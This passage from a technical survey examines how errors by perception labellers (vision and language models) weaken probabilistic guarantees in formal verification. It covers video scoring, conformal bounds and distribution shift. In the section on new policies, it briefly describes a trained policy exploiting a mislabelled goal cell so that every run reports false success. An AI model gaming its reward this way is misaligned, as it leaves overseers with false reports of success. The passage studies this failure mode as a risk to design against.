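> calibrated confidence = 0 if c is below the lower threshold, 1 if c is above the upper threshold, and 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − c₀))) otherwise.

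Here c is the raw confidence, and the researchers fit k and c₀ to the data. The curve converts confidence into estimated accuracy, but the thresholds make confident answers count as certain. If the detector is wrong in 2% of cases above the upper threshold, the later calculation doesn't include that error rate, and a single false report in that range gives "eventually p" a probability of 1.

### A Markov chain without memory

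The next step builds a probabilistic automaton for the video, in this case a Markov chain. With n propositions, each window gets up to 2^n states, one for every combination of true and false. The probability of moving from a state q in one window to a state q′ in the next is

> P(q to q′) = (product of cᵢ over the propositions true in q′) × (product of (1 − cᵢ) over the propositions false in q′).

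In Sharan and colleagues' example, the confidences for "cyclist turns" and "cyclist avoids obstacle" are 0.8 and 0.9, and the state where both hold gets a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The right-hand side does not depend on q. Every state in one window leads to the next window with the same probabilities, so the chain treats the windows as independent. The model checker, Storm, can handle any formula in its logic, but for the simplest ones the answer is easy to write down:

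> P(always p) = c₁ × c₂ × ... × c_T
>
> P(eventually p) = 1 − (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × ... × (1 − c_T).

Suppose a nearly still video shows a glowing lamp, and the labeller gives "lamp glows" a calibrated confidence of 0.95 in each of 20 windows. Multiplying the confidences gives "always lamp glows" a probability of 0.95^20, or 0.36. But the windows all look the same, so the answers are probably all right or all wrong, and the probability should be close to 0.95. Cutting the same video into 40 windows would lower the result to 0.13.

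"Eventually" has the opposite problem, which also kept the mining robot digging in one place. If a video contains no cat but the model gives "cat" a confidence of 0.05 in each of 20 windows, "eventually cat" gets a probability of 0.64. A lower threshold, below which confidences are set to 0, can prevent this, but it also turns a doubtful sighting of a real cat into a certain absence.

The chain also treats the propositions within a window as independent. One of NeuS-V's prompts produces the propositions "there is a boat" and "the boat is sailing leisurely". If each has a confidence of 0.8, the chain assigns probability 0.64 to both being true and 0.16 to only the second being true. Since the second proposition implies the first, the correct probabilities are 0.8 and 0.

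By its stated rule, Choi and colleagues' tool also leaves out any frame in which some proposition has a calibrated confidence of zero. This is reasonable in a search for matching scenes, but if the tool were used to verify "always p", it would skip the frames where p seemed to be missing.

### What the satisfaction probability means

The satisfaction probability for the taxiing aircraft described how often a run would go wrong, but a finished video either satisfies the formula or doesn't. NeuS-V's satisfaction probability is the probability that the formula would be true if each label were drawn independently at random, with its calibrated confidence as the probability of being true. It is a reasonable degree of belief about the video only if the confidences are accurate and the errors are independent.

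NeuS-V converts this probability into a rank between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the probabilities for a large sample of other videos, then averages the ranks for the four formulas to get its final score. A score of 0.7 therefore means roughly that the video did better than 70% of the sample. Using ranks seems sensible for comparing video generators, because a distortion that keeps the videos in the same order doesn't change their ranks, but a safety case would need the probability itself.

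### Agreement with human ratings

Sharan and colleagues generated 640 videos from 160 prompts with four text-to-video models. Twenty people rated from 1 to 5 how well each video matched its prompt, ignoring its visual quality. The correlation between these ratings and the NeuS-V scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across the video models, so the scores account for about a quarter to two-fifths of the variation in the ratings. Sharan and colleagues report that this correlation is more than five times that of existing metrics.

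Another test used real videos with human captions. The average score was 0.82 for matching captions and 0.30 for mismatched ones, compared with 0.78 and 0.40 for VBench, an established benchmark.

The agreement was weaker for more complex prompts. The correlations were between 0.58 and 0.70 for prompts with one temporal or logical operator, and between 0.27 and 0.44 for those with two. With three operators, they ranged from −0.01 to 0.78, but there were only 20 such prompts. The labels, the formulas or the human ratings could be responsible, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

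Changing the labeller made a large difference:

| Labeller | Frames per question | Average score of videos from one generator, Gen-3 | Correlation with human ratings, all four generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 3 | 0.61 | 0.48 to 0.62 |
| InternVL2-8B | 1 | 0.86 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 1 | 0.92 | −0.02 to 0.16 |

The highest scores came from Llama, the worst labeller. Sharan and colleagues explain that it tended to be overconfident even after they tried to calibrate it. Using three frames may help partly because some propositions describe movement. Choi and colleagues note that their tool, which labels single frames, can handle "man on a horse" but not "man falling from a horse".

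A correlation cannot show whether the probabilities are right, because halving every score would leave the correlation unchanged. A direct test would have people check whether about 80% of the videos with a satisfaction probability of about 0.8 satisfy the formula. Sharan and colleagues compare confidence with accuracy only for the COCO photographs, one label at a time.

### Labellers tested against true labels

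Where true labels exist, general-purpose models have often done well. In an early test in 2024, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o pictures of their Traffic Light world and asked for the colour of the cell that contained the agent. They fed its answers into the Naive and IBU methods and scored the resulting beliefs on the same 100 random runs they had used for their trained labellers. GPT-4o, with no training for the task, came close to a network trained on true labels and did far better than one with random weights. But naming a colour in a cleanly drawn grid is among the easiest labelling tasks. Also, an agent that enters the intersection in reverse cannot see the light, which limits any labeller and may have narrowed the gap between GPT-4o and the trained network. Li and colleagues did not train an agent on GPT-4o's labels.

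In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) measured label errors for rules that software agents have to follow, such as "if a valid invoice is received it must eventually be paid". A language model reads the agent's log and labels each step, and a separate program evaluates the formula. They prove that the program's verdicts of "satisfied" and "violated" are correct if the labeller never makes a mistake. The table gives the accuracy of four of the six labellers they tested, in three simulated environments.

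| Labeller | Truck deliveries | Cooking game | Science experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Alamdari and colleagues call the models highly effective labellers, which is fair for two of the environments, but in the truck environment more than one label in five was wrong. All six models scored between 0.77 and 0.79 there, although they differ greatly in size, so the errors probably have a common cause, such as ambiguous propositions or information missing from the log. If so, neither a larger model nor a vote among several would help much.

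Even 0.98 is hard to interpret without separate rates for false positives and false negatives. If an event happens at one step in 50, a labeller that never reports it is right 98% of the time.

Splitting the work between a labeller and a logic program still beat asking a language model to judge the whole log, and small labellers with the program did as well as or better than the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the true labels for every step did not reliably help them, which suggests that much of their difficulty was with the order and timing of events. In a separate test with invented logs, smaller models began to miss "A, and later B" when the events were about ten steps apart. The logic program makes no such errors at any distance if the labels are correct.

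*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a similar monitor for chatbot conversations. It points out that the monitor's logic cannot calculate a rate, so it cannot express the requirement that "the false-positive rate stays below a limit". Even a logic that could calculate rates would not be enough, because counting false positives requires knowing the true labels.

### What calibration says about a new proposition

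NeuS-V was calibrated on photographs and then used on generated video. Choi and colleagues show how much can change between data sets. They tested several object detectors on "(A and B) until C", using the same logic each time. The table gives F1 scores for finding the right frames.

| Detector | Clips stitched together from photographs | Waymo driving videos | NuScenes driving videos |
|---|---|---|---|
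| YOLOv8n | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

An engineer who chose a detector using the stitched photographs would have picked YOLOv8x, which did less than half as well as Mask R-CNN on both real driving datasets. These propositions were about ordinary objects such as buses and pedestrians, and "cyclist signals turn" is probably harder.

The false cases in NeuS-V's calibration data are also easier to detect than those in its videos. A random caption is usually obviously wrong, such as a description of a surfer paired with a photograph of a kitchen. In a video, the difficult frames are near misses, such as a cyclist who raises an arm to wave. A threshold calibrated on obvious mismatches may be no use for these frames.

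Calibration also depends on how often the proposition is true, as did the reliability of a detection by the office robot's coffee sensor. If half of the calibration pairs are true and a confidence of 0.9 is accurate for them, the same confidence corresponds to a probability of only 0.16 for an event that occurs in one window in 50.

Conformal prediction replaces the fitted curve with a guarantee. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) uses it to lower-bound the probability of detecting privacy-sensitive objects correctly in each frame, and derives a guarantee for an "always" requirement over a sequence of frames. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) defines a similar bound for identifying every object in an image, and *Proof-of-Perception* (2026) calibrates each step in a chain of visual reasoning. By the T × e bound,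 if each frame is labelled correctly with probability 0.999, the probability that all 300 frames of a ten-second clip are correct is only guaranteed to be at least 0.70.

The conformal guarantee is also an average over the propositions in the calibration data. If a labeller always gets 95 of 100 propositions right and always gets the other five wrong, a 95% guarantee is correct for a proposition picked at random from the same source. But if a formula contains one of the five, every label of that proposition is wrong. The guarantee doesn't apply to a new proposition that someone chooses because it matters for safety rather than at random.

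Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report its uncertainty, the evidence for each label, and the conditions under which the label should be reliable. But engineers need true labels for a proposition to estimate the error rate for it. If the labeller correctly labelled about 300 independent frames in which a dog is barking, engineers could be 95% confident that it misses barking less than 1% of the time. Another 300 frames without barking, also all labelled correctly, would give the same bound for false reports. The frames have to come from the kind of video the labeller will be used on. For a video of 20 windows, the T × e bound would then limit the chance of any error in "dog barking" to 20%.

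## What the cases assume about the labeller, and what happens when the assumptions fail

In each of the nine cases, the result about whole runs depends on some knowledge about a labeller and on an assumption that nobody can confirm from the labels alone.

| Case | What is known about the labeller | How its errors enter the model | Form of the result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle | Error rates from labelled readings | Multiplied together along the formula | Point estimate of the monitor's error rate | Errors at different moments are independent, given the truth |
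| Mining robot | Its own probabilities, plus the truth during training | Through a belief about progress on the task | Average reward | Training runs show how errors depend on each other |
| Office delivery robot | Sensitivity and specificity of each sensor | Through the learned reward machine and a belief | Average reward | The error rates are right, and so is the recorded outcome of every run |
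| Robot with an uncertain map | Probabilities for labels or positions | As a belief about the map | Certain success, or a lower bound on the satisfaction probability | The sensor is perfect, or the map's probabilities are right |
| Aircraft on a taxiway | Confusion matrix from 11,108 images | As random transitions in a Markov chain | Point probability, with an interval for short runs | Errors at different steps are independent |
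| Automatic braking | Detection counts in each distance bin | As intervals on the transition probabilities | High-confidence bound on the crash probability | A fitted curve captures how detection varies within a bin |
| Mountain car and racing car | Largest errors in calibration runs | As a margin around each estimate | Lower bound on the satisfaction probability, averaged over calibration sets | New runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs |
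| Driving system with contracts | Simulated tests and manufacturers' guarantees | As a condition that perception must meet | High-confidence lower bound | The manufacturers' guarantees hold |
| Video | The model's confidence, calibrated on photographs | As independent transitions | Score based on a point probability | The calibration carries over to video |

The average rewards for the mining and office robots are not bounds. The point probabilities for the underwater vehicle, the aircraft and the video can be too optimistic even if the main assumption is true, because the rates used to calculate them come from limited data. The other four cases give a lower bound on the probability of success, which holds only if the assumption in the last column is true.

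### How often papers state these assumptions

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed the assumptions in research on cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines under software control, such as cars and drones. They distinguish an abstract guarantee, which is about a model, from an operational guarantee, which is about the real system. An assumption connects the two:

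> if the model meets the guarantee and the assumption holds, the real system meets the guarantee.

They chose 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on run-time assurance. In each paper they looked for guarantees and the conditions they depend on, using cues such as "given" and "provided that" as well as "assume". They rewrote each condition as a statement that could turn out false, and left out any they couldn't rewrite this way, such as "the environment behaves reasonably". This gave 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags.

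More than half of the tags (53.8%) concerned the model, for example how it simplifies the system. Sensing and perception together made up only 8.5%. Safety guarantees were the most common, but perception made up a smaller share of their assumptions than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. The survey cites a safety proof by Yang and Ozay as an example of a sensing assumption stated in full. The proof assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing.

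The low figure for perception may partly reflect the method. Li and colleagues warn that their broadest tag, "system abstraction", may include some assumptions about perception, and that their search terms probably under-represented papers on perception. Authors short of space may also leave out conditions they checked, but readers can't use an unstated condition when applying a guarantee.

The survey recommends that authors state the sensor noise, delays and minimum detection rates that a guarantee requires, and show how the result changes when these get worse. The change can be large. When the detector's false-positive rate rose tenfold, the share of real losses that the underwater monitor missed rose from about 10% to 69%.

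### How many labels a guarantee needs

Suppose engineers compare n independent labels with the truth and find no errors. If the labeller's error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper bound on e is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e is about 3/n.

Now suppose that runs last 100 steps, and that label errors may reduce the satisfaction probability by at most 0.01. The engineers can bound the error rate per step and use the T × e bound, or they can bound the share of runs that contain an error:

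In a run of 100 steps, keeping the probability of a labelling error to 0.01 requires a per-step error rate e with 100 × e = 0.01, so e = 0.0001. By the rule of three, testing the labeller step by step then takes 3/0.0001 = 30,000 independent labels with no errors. Testing whole runs applies the 0.01 limit directly and takes 3/0.01 = 300 error-free runs.

Three hundred runs of 100 steps also contain 30,000 labels, so the engineers may have to check as many labels with the second method as with the first. But the first method needs 30,000 independent examples, such as one random image from each of 30,000 drives, while the second needs only 300 independent runs. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way.

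Suppose all 30,000 images come from 300 drives, and the labeller is either right on every image in a drive or wrong on every one. The images then count as only 300 independent examples. The error rate per step could be as high as 0.01, so T × e is 1 and the first method gives no guarantee. The second method still limits the loss to 0.01.

The braking study has data of this kind. Cleaveland and colleagues collected its 181,000 readings in 500 drives towards the same obstacle, a red Toyota Prius. A five-metre bin therefore has roughly 4,300 readings, about nine from each drive, but the confidence interval assumes they are all independent.

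A single error makes the requirement much harder to meet:

| Errors found | Labels needed to show e ≤ 0.0001 | Runs needed to show that at most 1% contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 300 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 470 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 630 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 1,050 |

The engineers have to choose the number of tests in advance. If they keep testing until the figures look good enough, they will accept a bad labeller more than 5% of the time.

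Counting failures of the whole system takes less effort than counting label errors, because label errors that cause no failure can be ignored. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) counts failures this way for a finished controller. If k of N fresh runs enter an unsafe state, it gives the probability of safety a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. For 300 runs without a failure, the 5th percentile of this distribution is 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99, which agrees with the 3/n rule. The result applies only to that controller and that safety requirement.

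Counting only the harmful label errors also reduces the number of labelled images needed. For "always not hazard", the harmful errors are missed hazards. If hazards are present at 2% of steps and the labeller misses 0.5% of them, it misses a hazard at 0.01% of steps. To establish that miss rate, engineers need about 600 independent images of hazards with no misses, instead of 30,000 random images. But this calculation depends on the 2% figure, and hazards may be more common where the system is deployed.

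### When deployment differs from calibration

Two simple formulas limit the damage when runs in deployment have a different distribution from the calibration runs. The first uses the total variation v, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The second uses a number G such that deployment makes no kind of run more than G times likelier:

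> P(success in deployment) ≥ P(success in calibration) − v
>
> P(failure in deployment) ≤ G × P(failure in calibration).

The table applies both to a car that fails in 1% of calibration runs. The conditions change only as shown in the first column.

| Change in deployment | v | G | Highest failure rate, using v | Highest failure rate, using G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog in 3% of runs instead of 2% | 0.01 | 1.5 | 2% | 1.5% |
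| Fog in 10% of runs instead of 2% | 0.08 | 5 | 9% | 5% |
| Snow in 1% of runs instead of none | 0.01 | no limit | 2% | no bound |

The 5% in the second row is exactly right if all the failures happen in fog. Half of the foggy calibration runs must then have failed, and the same failure rate in the 10% of deployment runs that are foggy gives 5% overall. The second formula, which uses G, gives a much tighter bound when failure rates are very low. If the car failed in only 0.01% of calibration runs, the same increase in fog would give a bound of 0.05% using G and 8.01% using v. But G gives no useful bound if deployment includes conditions that never occurred in calibration, however rare they are.

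Engineers can calculate v and G for fog if they know how often fog occurs and nothing else changes, but a camera's images can change in many other ways. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that such quantities are hard to evaluate, particularly for high-dimensional data, and that this has limited the practical use of conformal prediction under distribution shift. The validation test of Peper and colleagues avoids calculating v and G by comparing error rates in the new environment with the old intervals, but it needs true labels from the new environment.

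The engineers can also cause a distribution shift. Kaindl and Kramer propose adding edge cases and near misses to the training data until the bound on the error rate is low enough. They warn that this may break the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution.

### A new policy with the same labeller

Changing the policy changes the distribution of runs even if the labeller and the world stay the same. Suppose a robot stops in one of 100 cells, chosen at random, and its labeller always labels one of the empty cells as the goal, so 1% of runs produce a false report. A policy trained to maximise reported success may learn to stop in that cell every time, and then 100% of runs produce a false report. Training has made the bad runs 100 times more likely, so G is 100 and the second formula correctly allows a failure rate of 1.

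For any two policies, the ratio depends only on their choices:

> P(run under the new policy) / P(run under the old policy) = product, over all steps, of P(new policy takes the action) / P(old policy takes the action).

The probabilities for the world and the labeller are the same under both policies, so they cancel. But even if the new policy never makes an action more than 5% likelier, G could be as high as 1.05^100, or about 131, over 100 steps. If the new policy takes an action that the old policy never took, G has no upper limit.

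Often the change affects only which states the system visits. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes this as a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of errors in any given state does not. Error rates measured separately for each state then remain valid. The paper uses this by dividing the states into regions, but it also allows for a shift within each region, since a new policy may visit the harder states there more often.

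The braking study includes such a change. Cleaveland and colleagues collected the images at a constant 6 metres per second, then tested the braking controller on a car that started at 20 metres per second. The range of safety probabilities from their full method contained the measured rate for every bin width they tried. The version that used single estimates of the detection probabilities never contained it, and the version without the enlargement contained it only for small bins. Any shift in the detection rates caused by the change in driving therefore seems to have been small enough for the full method's intervals to cover. On a real road, hard braking tips the front of the car down and tilts the camera, which could change the detection rate at a given distance.

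The problem is harder when people react to the system. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls a shift "endogenous" when it comes from changes to the system's own controller. Pedestrians who step out in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one, so data from the slow car can be misleading about how they will behave around the fast one.

### Conformal bounds that allow for a shift

If engineers know a limit on the shift, they can keep the failure probability in deployment below α by calibrating the conformal bound for a stricter level, either α − v or α/G. The table shows the fewest calibration runs that give a finite bound for α = 0.05.

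| Largest shift allowed | Calibrate for a failure probability of | Fewest calibration runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 19 |
| v = 0.03 | 0.02 | 49 |
| v = 0.04 | 0.01 | 99 |
| v = 0.05 | 0 | no number is enough |
| G = 5 | 0.01 | 99 |
| G = 131 | 0.0004 | about 2,600 |

Lindemann and colleagues describe a general version of this approach, robust conformal prediction, which works with many measures of distance between distributions. They warn that a large shift can make the bound very conservative or infinite.

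They also describe two alternatives. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration runs that are likelier in deployment. It is less conservative, but the engineers must know how much likelier each run is, and only the inputs may shift. Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shift. After each step it adjusts the failure probability that it uses for the next bound:

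> next value = current value + γ × (α − miss),

where γ sets the speed of adjustment, and "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05, one miss lowers the value by as much as 19 successes raise it, so the share of misses tends towards 5% in the long run. This would allow a car to miss 50 times in a row and then succeed 950 times. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that adaptive methods generally fail to give probabilistic guarantees for control. For perception there is a further problem, which is that the method needs to know the true error after every step. A car that knew this would hardly need the bound.

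Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal directly with shifts caused by the policy. Their example is a car that has to avoid a pedestrian who reacts to it:

1. The car starts with a margin known to be safe. For instance, the pedestrian stays within 2 metres of the predicted path with the required probability.
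2. The engineers run the current plan many times and calculate a new conformal margin from the pedestrian's actual paths.
3. They work out how far the next plan could move the pedestrian, and add this distance to the margin.
4. The car uses the new margin for its next plan, and the process repeats.

The third step uses a constant β, which limits how far the pedestrian's path can change for each unit of change in the car's controls:

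> new margin = calibrated margin + β × largest change in the controls.

If the calibrated margin is 1.2 metres, β is 0.5 and the controls change by at most 0.4, the new margin is 1.4 metres. This is smaller than the original 2 metres, and the car's guarantee still holds.

The method requires someone to know β, which depends on how strongly the pedestrian reacts. β can also grow quickly with the length of the run. If a difference in the pedestrian's position can grow by 10% at each step, it can become 117 times larger in 50 steps. The engineers also need new calibration runs for every plan. With the formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use, they need at least 600 runs to be 95% sure of covering 95% of future runs. Many of these runs are avoidable, because taking the largest of 59 errors, as in the discussion of conformal bounds, gives the same assurance.

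To apply the same idea to perception, the engineers would need to bound how much the perception error can change when the car's path changes, which would be hard with a sensor like the racing car's lidar.

*Conformal Policy Control* instead chooses the limit on the ratio in advance. It starts from a policy known to be safe and restricts the new policy to keep the ratio below the limit, so nobody has to estimate the ratio. If the old policy fails in at most 0.2% of runs and the requirement allows 1%, the limit G can be 5. However, the new policy can't do anything the old one never did, even if it would be an improvement.

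### When the reference labels are wrong or disputed

All these calculations treat the reference labels as true. If people provided them, some will be wrong. Suppose the labeller disagrees with the annotators at a rate d, and the annotators are wrong at a rate r. Then

> the labeller's true error rate is between |d − r| and d + r.

A labeller that matches the annotators on 30,000 independent images has a disagreement rate of at most 0.0001. If the annotators are wrong on 0.5% of images, the labeller's true error rate could be as high as 0.0051, and the T × e bound for 100 steps rises from 0.01 to 0.51. Collecting more images would barely lower this bound, because almost all of it comes from the annotators' errors. The labeller and the annotators are also likely to make the same errors if they work from the same camera images. Glare may hide a pedestrian from both, and the test would then count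 the labeller's wrong label as correct.

Most of the nine cases avoid this problem by taking the true values from a simulator, where the exact position of every object is known. But the engineers then have to deal with the shift from simulation to reality. Lindemann and colleagues point out that even a photorealistic simulator will always differ from the real world.

Some propositions have no agreed truth value. One proposition from the video prompts is "The boat is sailing leisurely". No instrument can measure whether this is true, so calibration can only measure agreement with annotators. An engineer can make the proposition precise by defining it as the majority verdict of five people who follow written instructions, but the guarantee then applies to what such a panel would say.

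The panel may be inconsistent. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of saying "yes" to a borderline image. A panel of five then says "yes" 68% of the time, so even the best possible labeller will disagree with a new panel on 32% of such images. If 5% of images are borderline, the labeller's overall disagreement rate can't fall below 1.6%. T × e for 100 steps is then at least 1.6, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful, however good the labeller is.

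It would be better to change the specification. A designer can replace "too close to the pedestrian" with "less than 1.5 metres from the pedestrian", which equipment can check, though people may disagree about whether 1.5 metres is right. If a proposition is hard to measure, the annotators can mark borderline images as "unknown", and the designer can require the system to be acceptable whether the proposition is true or false in those images.

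### What run-time checks can restore

A check during the run can stop the system when conditions differ from those in calibration. Kaindl and Kramer suggest borrowing the "applicability domain" from chemical risk assessment, where it means the range of cases in which a model is reliable. The classifier's error rates must stay below their limits inside this domain, and outside it the classifier should give no answer.

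Such a check can reduce the effect of a shift. In the earlier example, snow in 1% of runs raised the bound on the failure rate from 1% to 2%. If a check detects snow in nine out of ten of these runs and stops the car safely before the snow can cause a failure, only 0.1% of runs continue in snow and the bound falls to 1.1%. But the engineers need examples of snow to know that the check works nine times out of ten. Stopping also makes the car less useful, and a car that usually stops is safe only in the sense that a vacuous contract is satisfied.

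The check may fail on the same inputs as the labeller. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that safety monitors also rely on noisy perception. If a labeller is wrong at 1% of steps and a check misses 10% of its errors, then 0.1% of steps contain an undetected error. But if the 10% was measured on artificial errors, and real errors come from glare that also makes the check fail, the figure could be close to 1%. The engineers therefore have to measure how often the labeller is wrong and the check raises no alarm, which again requires true labels.

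Some errors can be detected without true labels, because two sensors disagree or the reported sequence is impossible, such as a car moving 20 metres between two frames. These checks can't detect a consistent mistake, such as labelling a patch of pyrite as gold because it looks like gold every time, to every camera.

The best evidence about deployment comes from checking true outcomes there. For example, the person waiting for the coffee can confirm whether it arrived. If 300 randomly chosen deliveries all turn out to be real, the 3/n rule limits the failure rate under those conditions to about 1%, without any assumption about how conditions have shifted since calibration. However, this evidence arrives only after the deliveries, and a later change in the office or the policy can make it out of date. If people check one delivery in ten at random, they will also miss nine failures on average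 before they find the first, however rare failures are.
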